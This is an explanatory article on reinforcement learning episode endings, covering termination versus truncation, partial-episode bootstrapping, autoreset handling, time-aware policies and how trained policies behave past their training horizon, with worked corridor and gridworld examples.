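# Episode endings, time limits and what a trained policy does beyond its training horizon

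## Episodes, endings and the question they leave open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most of this training is divided into episodes. In each one, the program starts in some situation and acts until it reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time, and then the training setup resets for the next attempt. The program learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, which users often run for much longer than a training episode. For example, a robot that practiced making one cup of coffee at a time may have to work all morning. Even the people who trained a policy often don't know how it will behave when nobody ends the episode.

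### States, rewards and values

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Cell 5 has a charging dock and ends in a wall. An open stairwell lies to the left of cell 1. The robot's *state* is the cell it stands in, and its two *actions* are a step left and a step right. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. After every action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. The reward here is 1 for the step that brings the robot into the dock and 0 for every other step.

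Training aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast future rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 2 and always steps right collects the rewards 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. From cell 3 the return is 0.9, and from cell 4 it is 1. A policy's *value function* is a table of such numbers, giving the expected return from each state under that policy.

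The learner does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. It can play each episode to the end and average the returns. Most current algorithms instead use *bootstrapping*, which means estimating a state's value from the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate for cell 3 is 0.9. When the robot steps from cell 2 to cell 3 and receives no reward, the learner moves its estimate for cell 2 towards 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without waiting for the episode to end. Because each estimate depends on the next, an error in the value assigned to the last state spreads backwards to states far from it.

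### Why training stops and starts again

Some episodes end because the task is finished, as when a robot leaves a maze. Others end because the agent has failed in a way that makes further data worthless. In Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot, the robot cannot get up again after a fall (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*). Time limits are set for more practical reasons. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the most widely used software for such environments, mentions three: stopping agents that would otherwise wander in circles forever, making it convenient to process data in batches, and giving agents varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives the most weight to varied experience, because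 an agent usually learns more from many short snippets with different starting states than from one long run.

Resetting a learner to a starting state during training can greatly improve what it learns. Wan and colleagues trained four standard algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, then repeated the training with a small chance of a reset at each step, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. In Swimmer, where a snake-like robot has to move forward, these rare resets improved the final reward rate of one algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, by 1,384 percent. Without resets, the learner in a task where a humanoid has to stand up got stuck for long stretches in a small, poor region of states, although a way out existed. In Swimmer, the angle of the robot's front tip drifted from 0 to about −50 radians over the first million steps, so the learner kept receiving input values that were new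 to it. Much of the loss disappeared when the researchers wrapped the angle to stay within a single turn, which doesn't change the physics.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found something similar with a two-jointed arm that has to reach one target after another. The arm learned the task when it was reset to its initial pose every 50 steps. Without these resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm often sat still or stayed jammed against the limit of its base joint. They describe episodes and resets as "task accessories", parts of the setup that speed up learning but are not essential to the problem.

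Both papers rightly treat the stuck arm and the drifting angle as obstacles to learning. They also show where a policy and its surroundings can end up when nothing interrupts them. The comparison with a finished policy is imperfect, because the policies in these experiments were still changing while they got stuck. But a reset that frees the learner from such a state also removes that state from the data, and anyone who later inspects the finished policy will find few traces of it.

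### Goal, failure and time-out

An episode in the corridor can end in three ways: the robot enters the dock, steps into the stairwell, or reaches a limit of, say, ten steps while moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2. The first two endings depend on the state the robot has reached, while the third depends on a step counter and can happen in any cell.

The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* uses "termination" for an ending at a *terminal state*, which is part of the task's definition. Its examples are success, failure and a robot falling. An ending imposed by a condition outside the task is a "truncation", usually a *time-out*. Some time limits are part of the task, as in a timed game, and these count as terminations. Because "termination" covers both success and failure, readers of a log can't tell from that label alone whether an episode went well.

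Each of these endings is followed by a *reset*, the jump to a new start state. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, when its torso tilts backward, or after 1,000 steps. The simulator then instantly places the robot upright at the origin with a little random noise. Farrahi and Mahmood stress that endings and resets are separate events that tend to coincide. A setup can reset the robot several times within one episode, or reset it in a task that has no episodes.

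The reset hides different things depending on how the episode ended. After a fall it hides very little, because a Hopper on the ground would have stayed there. After a time-out it interrupts ordinary behavior, and the next step would have looked much like the one before. After a goal it hides how the policy acts at the goal, which is what one would want to know for many uses. On physical hardware, somebody also has to perform the reset, by hand or with a second policy, and a robot in use may get no such help.

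### The terminal state as an absorbing state

The formula for the return is an infinite sum, but an episode has a last step. Textbooks handle this by treating the episode as if it never stops. When the process reaches a terminal state, it enters an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. The robot that starts in cell 2 then receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and the infinite sum is 0.81, the same as the finite one. The value of the terminal state is zero because only zero rewards follow it.

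With this convention, the same formula also works for tasks that never end, such as managing an inventory or recommending content. In those tasks, a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If every episode is sure to end, γ can equal 1.

The absorbing state is a device for adding up rewards and doesn't necessarily describe what the robot would do next. The formula assumes that the robot stays in the dock forever and earns zero reward, but nothing in the policy keeps it there. For a fallen Hopper, this assumption matches the physics because the robot cannot leave its final state. For the charging dock, whether it holds depends on what the policy does next, which the formula leaves out. For a time-out it is false, since the last state had a successor and only the counter prevented the robot from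 reaching it. Pardo and colleagues note that the usual formula still treats time-outs as entries into an absorbing state, which can distort the values that the policy learns from.

*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) separates the task, which ends, from the learning environment, which is an infinite loop of episodes. In that loop, a terminal state is followed by the start of the next episode, whatever action the policy picks there. So the dock leads back to itself in the formula, and to a fresh start in some other cell in training. The policy's action at the dock affects what happens next only in a building where the robot is left switched on.

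### What the training data leave undetermined

Two policies for the corridor could both step right in cells 1 to 4 but differ in cell 5. There, the first steps right again, which presses the robot against the wall and keeps it at the dock, and the second steps left. During training the robot never acts in cell 5, because the episode ends when it arrives. The two policies therefore generate the same data, earn the same returns and succeed 100 percent of the time. If episodes no longer end on arrival, the first policy keeps the robot at the dock permanently, while the second moves it back and forth between cells 4 and 5, so it spends half its time away from the dock.

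Training gave no reason to prefer one to the other. A learner that stores its values in a table never updates the row for cell 5, and a neural network will output some action there by extrapolating from the other cells. Looking at the reward does not help either, because it is given for entering the dock. If the ending is removed and the reward is unchanged, shuttling earns a return of about 4.7 from the dock onwards and staying put earns nothing. The reward's designer was relying on the episode ending at the dock to make the reward sensible.

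The usual ways of measuring success don't test whether a policy maintains the goal condition after reaching it. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on training robots with rewards from a video-and-language model, describes a typical protocol in which each test episode starts from a reset, runs for a fixed number of steps, and counts as a success if the goal condition holds at any step. A robot whose task is to open a drawer therefore passes even if it then closes the drawer again.

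Time-outs leave a similar uncertainty, as two results from Pardo and colleagues show. They trained one Hopper policy on 300-step episodes, with the remaining time among its inputs. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, gaining distance in a "photo finish" that would end in a fall if the simulation continued. Another policy, trained on episodes of only 200 steps but with a different treatment of the time limit, kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The length of the training episodes was thus a poor guide to how long the behavior would last.

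A policy can also depend on the reset without anyone noticing. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a low-cost robot arm with two policies, one that places a cube in a tray and one that takes it out. The placing policy succeeded the first time when it ran on its own. In the continuous loop it failed five times out of five, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, while every demonstration in its training data began from a fixed home pose. Sending the arm home between attempts removed that failure. Even with this homing move, the policy succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts in later unattended sessions, compared with 10 of 10 in earlier trials from hand-placed starts. Five attempts are few, and these policies learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, but the cause was clear enough and does not depend on the training method.

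### Who needs the answer, and in what order to look for it

A policy sometimes has to work for longer than any of its training episodes, and an engineer then needs to know whether it will keep working. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose robot policy partly on separate episodes, each labeled with its outcome, and then ran it making espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Each drink started with whatever mess the last one left. The run shows that the policy can keep working under those conditions, though only for that machine and that task. A success rate from separate trials cannot show this, because each trial starts tidy.

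A theorist can also use the answer to infer a policy's aim from the states it converges to. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, for instance, defines an optimizing system by the small set of configurations towards which it tends to evolve. Episode data can easily mislead this kind of inference. Every successful episode in the corridor finishes in cell 5, so a reader who looked only at final states would conclude that both policies converge on the dock. That conclusion is wrong for the second policy, whose data finish at the dock because the training setup ended the episodes there.

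Studying what a policy does beyond its training horizon starts with sorting the episode endings into goals, failures and time-outs. The next step is to find out what value the learner gave to the last state in each kind of ending, and whether the policy's input included the time. After that comes the *extended run*, in which the finished policy continues past the goal or past the greatest number of steps it had in training. Interpretation comes last, because the same behaviour can be expected or a defect depending on what the policy was meant to do. If a Hopper was trained to cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps, a fall at step 301 is consistent with its training. If its makers wanted it to hop indefinitely, the same fall is a defect, and the way they handled the time limit is the likely place to look for the cause.

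## Deciding whether an ending belongs to the task or only to training

For every way an episode can end, the person who sets up training has to decide whether the task is over or training has only cut the episode short. A terminal state has a value of zero, but after a time-out the learner has to estimate the reward the robot would have received if the episode had continued. Bootstrapping spreads errors back to earlier steps, so a wrong decision about one step per episode can change the whole policy.

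### Two targets for the last step

Pardo and colleagues derive the right number by cutting the return in two at the time limit. If n steps remain before the limit, then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿG′

where G′ is the return that the robot would collect after the limit. The episode contains the rewards up to rₙ, and the reset prevents anybody from observing G′. But the expected size of G′ is by definition the value of the last state, and the learner already keeps an estimate of that. With one step remaining, the formula gives the *target*, the number towards which the learner moves its estimate for the current state:

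- at a terminal state: target = r
- at every other step, including a time-out: target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Pardo and colleagues call the use of the second line at time-outs *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

In the corridor with the charging dock, suppose the tenth and last step takes the robot from cell 3 to cell 4, with no reward. Cell 4 has a value of 1, so the target for cell 3 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A learner that treats the time-out as a terminal state uses a target of 0 instead, so it lowers its estimate for cell 3 even though the robot ended one step from the dock.

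If the task itself required the robot to dock within ten steps, rewards after the tenth step would not count, and the target at the deadline would be the reward alone. The value of a cell would then depend on the time left. Cell 2, for example, would be worth 0.81 with ten steps to go and nothing with two. A learner can represent this only if its input includes the remaining time.

### Which endings belong to the task

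The same event can end the task or only the training episode, depending on what the policy is for. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a terminal state, the car should optimize for exactly that many laps, and it doesn't matter if it would crash just after the line. If the finish is a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, so it earns less within the race but drives more safely towards the end. Either policy can be correct, depending on whether the car will have to keep driving after it finishes.

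Endings other than time-outs can also come from outside the task. The Farama Foundation counts a robot leaving its permitted area as a truncation if the boundary is only a physical limit of the setup. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats a supervisor's emergency stop the same way. Pardo and colleagues consider bootstrapping valid after any ending that the task did not cause, such as when a training scheme stops an episode once the agent enters states it already knows well.

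However, bootstrapping needs a reliable value estimate for the last state, which is hard to get at a boundary. A time-out can happen almost anywhere, so the last state of one episode usually appears in the middle of others, and the learner has data on what follows it. But no episode continues from a state beyond the boundary, so no data can correct the estimate there. The same problem arises with a time limit if every episode starts in the same place and the robot reaches some states only on its last step. The bootstrapping formula is still correct in that case, but it uses a value estimate that no data has corrected. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states.

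### How large the error is

A task with a single state shows the size of the error. Every step earns a reward of 1 and nothing ever ends, so with γ = 0.99 the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now training stops every T steps, and the learner takes each time-out for a terminal state. One update in T has the target 1, and all the others have the target 1 + 0.99V, where V is the current estimate. The estimate settles where it equals the average target:

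V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − 1/T))

The learned value is about 91 with episodes of 1,000 steps, 75 with 300 steps and 34 with 50 steps. A learner that averages complete returns instead of bootstrapping learns even lower values, about 69 with 300 steps and 22 with 50, because all its returns stop at the limit.

If the values were all too low by the same factor, the best action would still look best. But the learner in this example behaves as if its discount factor were 0.99(1 − 1/T), which is about 0.97 for 50-step episodes. A reward 50 steps away then counts for 22 percent of its size instead of 61 percent. In a task with real choices, such a learner will prefer small rewards nearby to larger ones further off.

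The direction of the error depends on the sign of the rewards. If every step gives a reward of −1, the true value is −100 and the learned value for 50-step episodes is −34. Time-outs then appear to prevent further negative rewards, so states where they often happen look better than they are.

### The Two-Goal Gridworld

Pardo and colleagues built a small grid in which training on the wrong target leads to the wrong policy. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right cell and 20 for reaching the bottom-left cell. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying in place gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. The researchers trained three versions of Q-learning, which keeps a table of values for every action in every cell. They trained each version with random actions and a discount factor of 0.99 until the values stopped changing.

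The standard learner treats time-outs as terminal and has no clock. It always heads for the closest goal, even when it can't get there in three steps. The time-aware learner has a separate table for each time step. It heads for the closest goal if it can arrive in time and otherwise stays where it is. The learner with partial-episode bootstrapping heads for the goal worth 50, no matter where it starts.

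The standard learner's values explain its behavior. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. For cells further away, two-thirds of updates bootstrap from the next cell, and the rest use only the move's reward of −1. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, the value of each of these cells is therefore −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (value of the next cell on the way). This gives about 31 two steps from the goal, 20 at three steps and 12 at four.

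If the three-step limit is part of the task, the value of 12 is too high, because the agent can't reach a goal four steps away and can do no better than stay put and earn 0. The excess comes from the values of cells nearer the goal. Each update covers only one step, and the table doesn't record how much time is left, so it can't account for a path that is longer than the episode allows. Methods that use complete returns avoid this error because no three-step episode contains a reward from four steps away.

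If the limit exists only for training, the same 12 is far too low. Over an unlimited run, a goal of 50 at a distance of four steps is worth about 45. The error can also change which goal the agent chooses. From a cell one step from the smaller goal and six steps from the larger one, the standard learner, by the formula, values the route to the smaller goal at 19 and the route to the larger one at less than 4, so it collects the 20. Without a limit, the longer route is worth about 42, so the agent should take it. The standard learner leaves out future reward that the policy would receive.

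Its policy is therefore wrong for both versions of the task, and reinterpreting the time limit after training won't fix it. Scores from training-length episodes are also no guide to which learner is better for long runs. Starting from that same cell, the time-aware learner scores 19 in three steps. The learner with partial-episode bootstrapping does best without a limit, but it spends its three steps walking towards the larger goal and scores −3.

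### Time-outs in stored experience

Many algorithms keep past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, which makes a mislabeled time-out more harmful. A poor policy often times out before reaching the goal. Those time-outs are still in the buffer after the policy has improved enough to reach the goal in time, so the algorithm keeps training on them as endings in places where the task doesn't end.

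Pardo and colleagues tested this on a gridworld from a 2017 study by Zhang and Sutton, who had found that large replay buffers can badly hurt learning. The agent starts in a fixed cell and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a fixed goal, and each episode times out after 200 steps. When time-outs were treated as terminal, performance over 30 runs fell quickly as the buffer grew, as in the earlier study. When the learner bootstrapped at time-outs instead, it learned much faster and the buffer size made almost no difference, so much of the apparent weakness of replay came from how the time limit was handled. The paper is inconsistent about discounting, with none in the text and a factor of 0.99 in a caption, but the comparison is the same in either case.

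### Evidence from standard robot tasks

Partial-episode bootstrapping also gave Pardo and colleagues much better results on long runs of Hopper and a cube-pushing task after training on short episodes. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare dozens of design choices, and found that handling the time limit correctly made no visible difference. They say this is probably because their limit was 1,000 steps, and they recommend ignoring the issue when limits are long.

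The one-state formula supports that explanation, since it gives a learned value of 91 where the true value is 100. But whether 1,000 steps is long depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the same formula gives 500 where the true value is 1,000. The recommendation is safe only when the limit is many times larger than 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter.

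In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that handling the time limit correctly improved results significantly, with the same limit of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The gain was largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that reach the time limit more readily than the others. They used TD3, which learns from a replay buffer, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues studied algorithms that learn from fresh data. Repeated training on the same wrong targets may explain part of the disagreement, but the two groups also used different simulators and scores, so the cause is still uncertain. Since correct handling takes very little extra work, there is little reason to rely on the limit being long enough.

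### Separate flags for termination and time-out

The learner can choose the right target only if the environment reports why an episode ended. In older versions of Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, each step returned a single flag called "done", and the information about time limits was in a side channel that many programmers did not know about. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation looked at the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and found that only one handled time-outs correctly.

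From version 0.26 onwards, each step returns two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The correct target, as the Farama Foundation sets it out, then fits on one line:

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × (estimated value of the next state)

The developers considered less disruptive designs, such as a "done" flag with extra information inside it. They rejected these because old programs would have kept running without an error message and kept computing the wrong target. Programmers can still make the same mistake with two flags. A program has to reset when an episode ends for any reason, so they often merge the flags into one, and using the merged flag in the target brings back the old error. If a robot falls on the last permitted step, both flags are true, and termination takes precedence because no reward follows the fall.

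The distinction is now common in research software. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for training on graphics processors, returns separate flags for the two kinds of ending, as does Gymnax from version 1.0. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored data.

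### The last state before the reset

A program can set the flag correctly and still compute the target from the wrong state. Researchers usually run many copies of an environment in parallel, and the software resets each copy automatically when its episode ends, so the observation it returns may belong to the next episode. In the corridor, suppose an episode times out in cell 4 and the next one starts in cell 2. The correct target for the last step is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but a program that uses the value of cell 2 computes 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. This error is harder to notice than a target of zero because 0.73 looks reasonable.

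Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways in which Gymnasium can handle the reset:

- In same-step mode, the software resets at once and returns the first observation of the new episode. The program has to fetch the last observation of the old one from a separate field called "final_obs".
- In next-step mode, the default, the software returns the true last observation and performs the reset on the following call, where it ignores the policy's action. That call produces a false step from the end of one episode to the start of the next, which the program must leave out of training.
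- In disabled mode, nothing happens automatically and the program resets each copy itself.

Code written for one autoreset mode gives wrong results in another. *The Value of Autoresetting* notes that next-step mode can save time when resets are slow, as in video games, but adds one unusable step per episode. The extra step hardly matters in episodes of 1,000 steps, but it would make up a quarter of all recorded steps in a task with three-step episodes.

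### The change to advantage estimation

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used training algorithms, adjusts its policy according to the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better the action turned out than the value estimate had predicted. It usually computes advantages backwards from the end of the data with two formulas:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

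The first is a one-step error, equal to the reward plus the next value, minus the value the learner had predicted. The second adds up these errors over later steps, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum reaches.

An ending affects both formulas, and Zehnder (2026) gives the rule in *rl-triton*. At a termination, the next value is zero and the sum stops. At a time-out, the next value is the estimate for the true last state, and the sum also stops, because the steps that follow in the data belong to another episode. If the batch of data runs out while an episode is still going, the last one-step error uses the estimate for the next state, and the sum stops there too.

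In the one-state task with the correct value of 100, the one-step error at a time-out is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, as it should be. If the program treats the time-out as terminal, the error is 1 − 100 = −99. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the action taken ten steps earlier still receives about −54 from this mistake, so the policy is pushed strongly away from whatever it was doing when time ran out. The opposite mistake is to ignore the time-out and keep summing errors into the next episode, which gives actions at the end of one episode credit or blame for events in the next.

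### Recent methods for stored data and for value pretraining

Algorithms with a replay buffer need one more precaution, which Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap* for Soft Actor-Critic on simulated legged robots. PPO uses its data immediately and then discards it, so it can estimate the value of the last state once, when the episode times out. In a replay buffer, that estimate would go out of date as the policy and value estimates change. Sabatini and colleagues therefore store the state itself, as it was just before the reset, with a time-out marker, and estimate its value again whenever the transition is sampled. They also add up five steps of reward before bootstrapping. A fall or a time-out within those steps ends the sum early, but after a time-out they add the estimated value of the state the robot had reached.

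The resulting algorithm matched PPO on seven robots, using the reward functions designed for PPO. Earlier versions of Soft Actor-Critic had failed to do this in such massively parallel simulation. The new algorithm still took considerably more computing time than PPO. The researchers also changed the action limits and the initial exploration, so the result does not show how much the time-out correction contributed.

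Bootstrapping is impossible when no value estimate exists yet. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, faced this problem when they trained a value network from scratch on the complete returns of an existing policy. Their solution is an *extended step limit*: they let the policy run past the normal limit T until the remaining rewards hardly matter. If no reward is larger than r_max and the error in the return may be at most τ, the new limit is

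T_ext = T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1, the extension is about 460 steps whatever the original limit, so a 50-step episode would become about ten times as long. Over 15 simulated tasks, the extension reduced the number of steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4 percent, compared with the same method without it. It provides data on what happens after the limit, where partial-episode bootstrapping relies on a guess. However, it requires an environment that can keep running, and the extra steps take a lot of time to run on a real robot.

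### Truncation bias when judging a finished policy

Time limits distort evaluation as well as training. Evaluators typically record only whether each of a robot's test runs reached the goal or timed out, and they count timeouts as failures even though some of those robots were about to succeed. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) call the resulting underestimate *truncation bias* in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*. It is worst for policies that recover from mistakes, such as a robot that drops a bowl and picks it up again, because recovery takes time.

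The correction works on recorded runs in two stages. The first uses only the successful runs and gives each state a value between −1, for a completed task, and 1, for a task that will never succeed. A state k steps before success gets 1 − 2γᵏ. The second stage goes through all the runs, including those that timed out. If a state in a timed-out run closely resembles one from a successful run, it gets that state's lower value, which then spreads to the states before it. A timed-out run keeps the value of a failure only if none of its states closely resembles one from a successful run.

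Wang and colleagues tested this method on two simulated robot tasks and on recordings of people folding cloth by remote control. In all three, it was the best at recognizing successful runs while they were still in progress, and for cloth folding it scored more than twice as high as the next-best method. But it was also more likely to give optimistic values to runs that never succeeded. The benefit was smallest for a policy that put a square nut on a peg. That policy never recovered after dropping the nut, so most of its time-outs really were failures. The test scores still rely on the recorded outcomes, so finding out which timed-out runs would have succeeded with more time would require letting the robot continue.

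### How the mistakes show up in logs

Most of these errors show up at episode boundaries. The most useful plot shows the average one-step error δ, as the training code computes it, against the step number within the episode. Once the value estimates have settled, the curve should stay close to zero all the way to the time limit.

| Mistake | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| The learner takes time-outs for terminal states | δ jumps at the limit by about the full value of the last state, downwards if rewards are positive |
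| The program bootstraps from the first state after the reset | δ jumps by γ times the difference in value between the new start state and the true last state |
| The sum of errors runs on into the next episode | Advantages just before a time-out rise and fall with rewards from the following episode |
| The program keeps the false step in next-step mode | The data contain one more step per episode than the policy actually took |
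| The learner takes a real deadline for a time-out | Predicted values stay high near the deadline while the rewards still to come shrink to zero |
| Evaluators count time-outs as failures | The success rate of an unchanged policy rises when it gets more time |

The second error can be nearly invisible in this plot if start states and last states have similar values. It is safer to check directly, by forcing a time-out and comparing the state used to compute the target with the first state of the next episode.

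Learning curves give slower and less specific hints. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, standard PPO at first kept up with a version that received the remaining time, then leveled off on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid. As the simulated robots got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often, so the share of conflicting targets grew. A plateau that begins when episodes start to last the full length is therefore a reason to check the time-out code, as is strong sensitivity to the size of the replay buffer.

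Whether a predicted value is wrong can depend on whether the time limit belongs to the task. On a task where the robot balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps, standard PPO learned a constant value, while the version with a clock learned one that declined towards the limit. If the limit is a real deadline, the constant is wrong because fewer rewards remain as the deadline approaches. If the pole should stay up indefinitely, the value should be constant, but PPO's constant is at the wrong level. Comparing it with the discounted sum of rewards from a run that continues well past the limit shows the size of the error.

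## Deciding whether the policy should see the time remaining

When a time limit is a real deadline, an action that would be foolish early on can be the best one at the end, because its bad consequences would come after the deadline, when they no longer count. A policy can use this only if its input includes the time left. A policy with this input is called a *time-aware policy*, and it has no training for what happens if it keeps running past the deadline.

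### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state task. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave state B, and every step there gives a reward of −1. The episode lasts T steps, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

*Backward induction* finds the best policy by starting at the last step and working back. With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns nothing, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses 1 in the trap. Staying earns nothing but leaves the agent in A with one step left, which is worth 1. In general, jumping with n steps left is worth 1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n.

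| Steps left | Value of staying | Value of jumping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | jump |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | stay |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | stay |
| 10 | 1 | −8 | stay |

The best policy stays for T − 1 steps and then jumps, scoring 1. A policy that can't see the time remaining has to treat every visit to A alike. It scores 2 − T if it always jumps and 0 if it always stays. Choosing at random helps only slightly in a two-step episode, where jumping with a probability of one half averages 0.25. In episodes of three or more steps, any nonzero probability of jumping makes the average negative.

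Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume the *Markov property*, which means that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. With a deadline, the time left is part of that state. If the input omits it, the deadline looks like a random event that can end the episode after an ordinary action, with a probability that depends on the policy. If the limit is T steps, one in every T steps taken in state A ends the episode when the agent always stays there, but none do when it always leaves early.

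The values from which the policy learns shift in the same way when the policy changes. Suppose T is 10 and the agent jumps on the first step. It spends nine steps in the trap, the last of which ends the episode, so the learned value of the trap satisfies V = −1 + (8/9)V, which gives −9. If the agent jumps on the ninth step instead, it spends only the final step in the trap, and the learned value is −1.

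Adding time to the state turns a task with a deadline into one that standard algorithms can solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (Harada, 1997), an early statement of this remedy, showed that it is inefficient because it doesn't use what is already known about the task. With a separate table row for each cell and each of T time steps, the agent has to learn T times as many values, although the clock always moves the same way. If the rewards and the physics don't depend on the time, one observed step can update the values for every possible time left. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* later defined further versions of Q-learning for tasks with a deadline.

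### The Queue of Cars and 19 control tasks

In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars task, how much risk is worth taking depends on the time remaining. The agent drives behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit that gives a reward of 1. If it waits, it has a 50 percent chance of advancing one slot. Trying to overtake raises that chance to 80 percent but carries a 10 percent chance of a crash, which ends the episode. The time limit is 15 steps in an earlier workshop version of the paper.

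When the agent is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds 80 percent of the time and waiting 50 percent. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if that fails succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for overtaking at once. Over the whole task, an agent that always waits reaches the exit in time in about 30 percent of episodes, and one that always overtakes in about 35 percent. The best rule that fixes one action for each slot reaches about 43 percent. A policy that also sees the time remaining, computed by backward induction, reaches about 60 percent.

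Pardo and colleagues' time-aware version of PPO learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Standard PPO learned worse mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which varied with the random seed.

They also compared the two versions on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. The limit was 1,000 steps in all but one task, and both versions treated it as a real ending. The clock improved scores on several tasks when γ was 0.99. When γ was 1, the advantage was larger, and standard PPO often diverged. In a task that pays 1 per step, a state is worth about 100 with 1,000 steps left and about 95 with 300 left when γ = 0.99. When γ = 1, the same state is worth anything from 1,000 to 1, depending on the steps left, so a learner without a clock has to average targets that differ much more.

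Including the time remaining in the observation can make value estimates more accurate during training and let the policy act differently near the end of an episode. In tasks such as balancing a pole, the best action hardly depends on the time, so most of the gain probably comes from better value estimates. A designer who wants only the better estimates could give the time remaining to the value network but not to the policy.

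Policies without a clock still often do well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons: the limit may be too long to matter, a low discount factor may reduce the confusion caused by not seeing the time, or the agent may rarely meet the same state at different times. The observations may also contain something that changes with time, such as the distance travelled. The policy then has an unintended clock, which matters if someone later runs it for longer than the training episodes.

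### The Hopper's final leap

The Hopper that throws itself forward just before its 300-step limit follows a more realistic version of the Last Moment policy. It earned reward for moving forward and a bonus for every step it stayed up. For most of the episode, a fall would have lost it all the reward still to come, but just before the limit there was almost no reward left to lose by leaping.

Pardo and colleagues found this leap consistently in the time-aware policies but not in those without a clock. With γ = 1, the policies without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying up. The leap is therefore the better solution to the 300-step task. They infer from the robot's last pose that it would fall afterwards, but give no measurements from beyond step 300.

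### The turnpike property

The Hopper hopped normally for most of its 300 steps, although its training rewarded nothing beyond them. Results from *optimal control*, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system, help to explain why. Over a long horizon, the best plan often moves quickly to a good steady state, stays near it for most of the time and leaves it only near the end. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) traces the name of this *turnpike property* to a book by the economist Paul Samuelson and two co-authors, who compared long-run economic growth to a trip by motorway. If the start and destination are far enough apart, the motorway is worth taking even if it adds some distance at either end.

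*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) uses a fishery as an example. The fish density x changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate, and the profit per unit of time is 2xu − x − 2u. The best density to maintain is 2.75, with a fishing rate of 2.25 to offset the growth of the stock. From each of three starting densities, the best plan brings the stock to 2.75 and then holds it there. Near the end, the fleet fishes at the maximum rate of 5, which raises the profit rate from about 5 to almost 15 at first but depletes the stock. This is optimal because fish left in the water are worth nothing once the plan is over, much as a standing Hopper is worth nothing after step 300.

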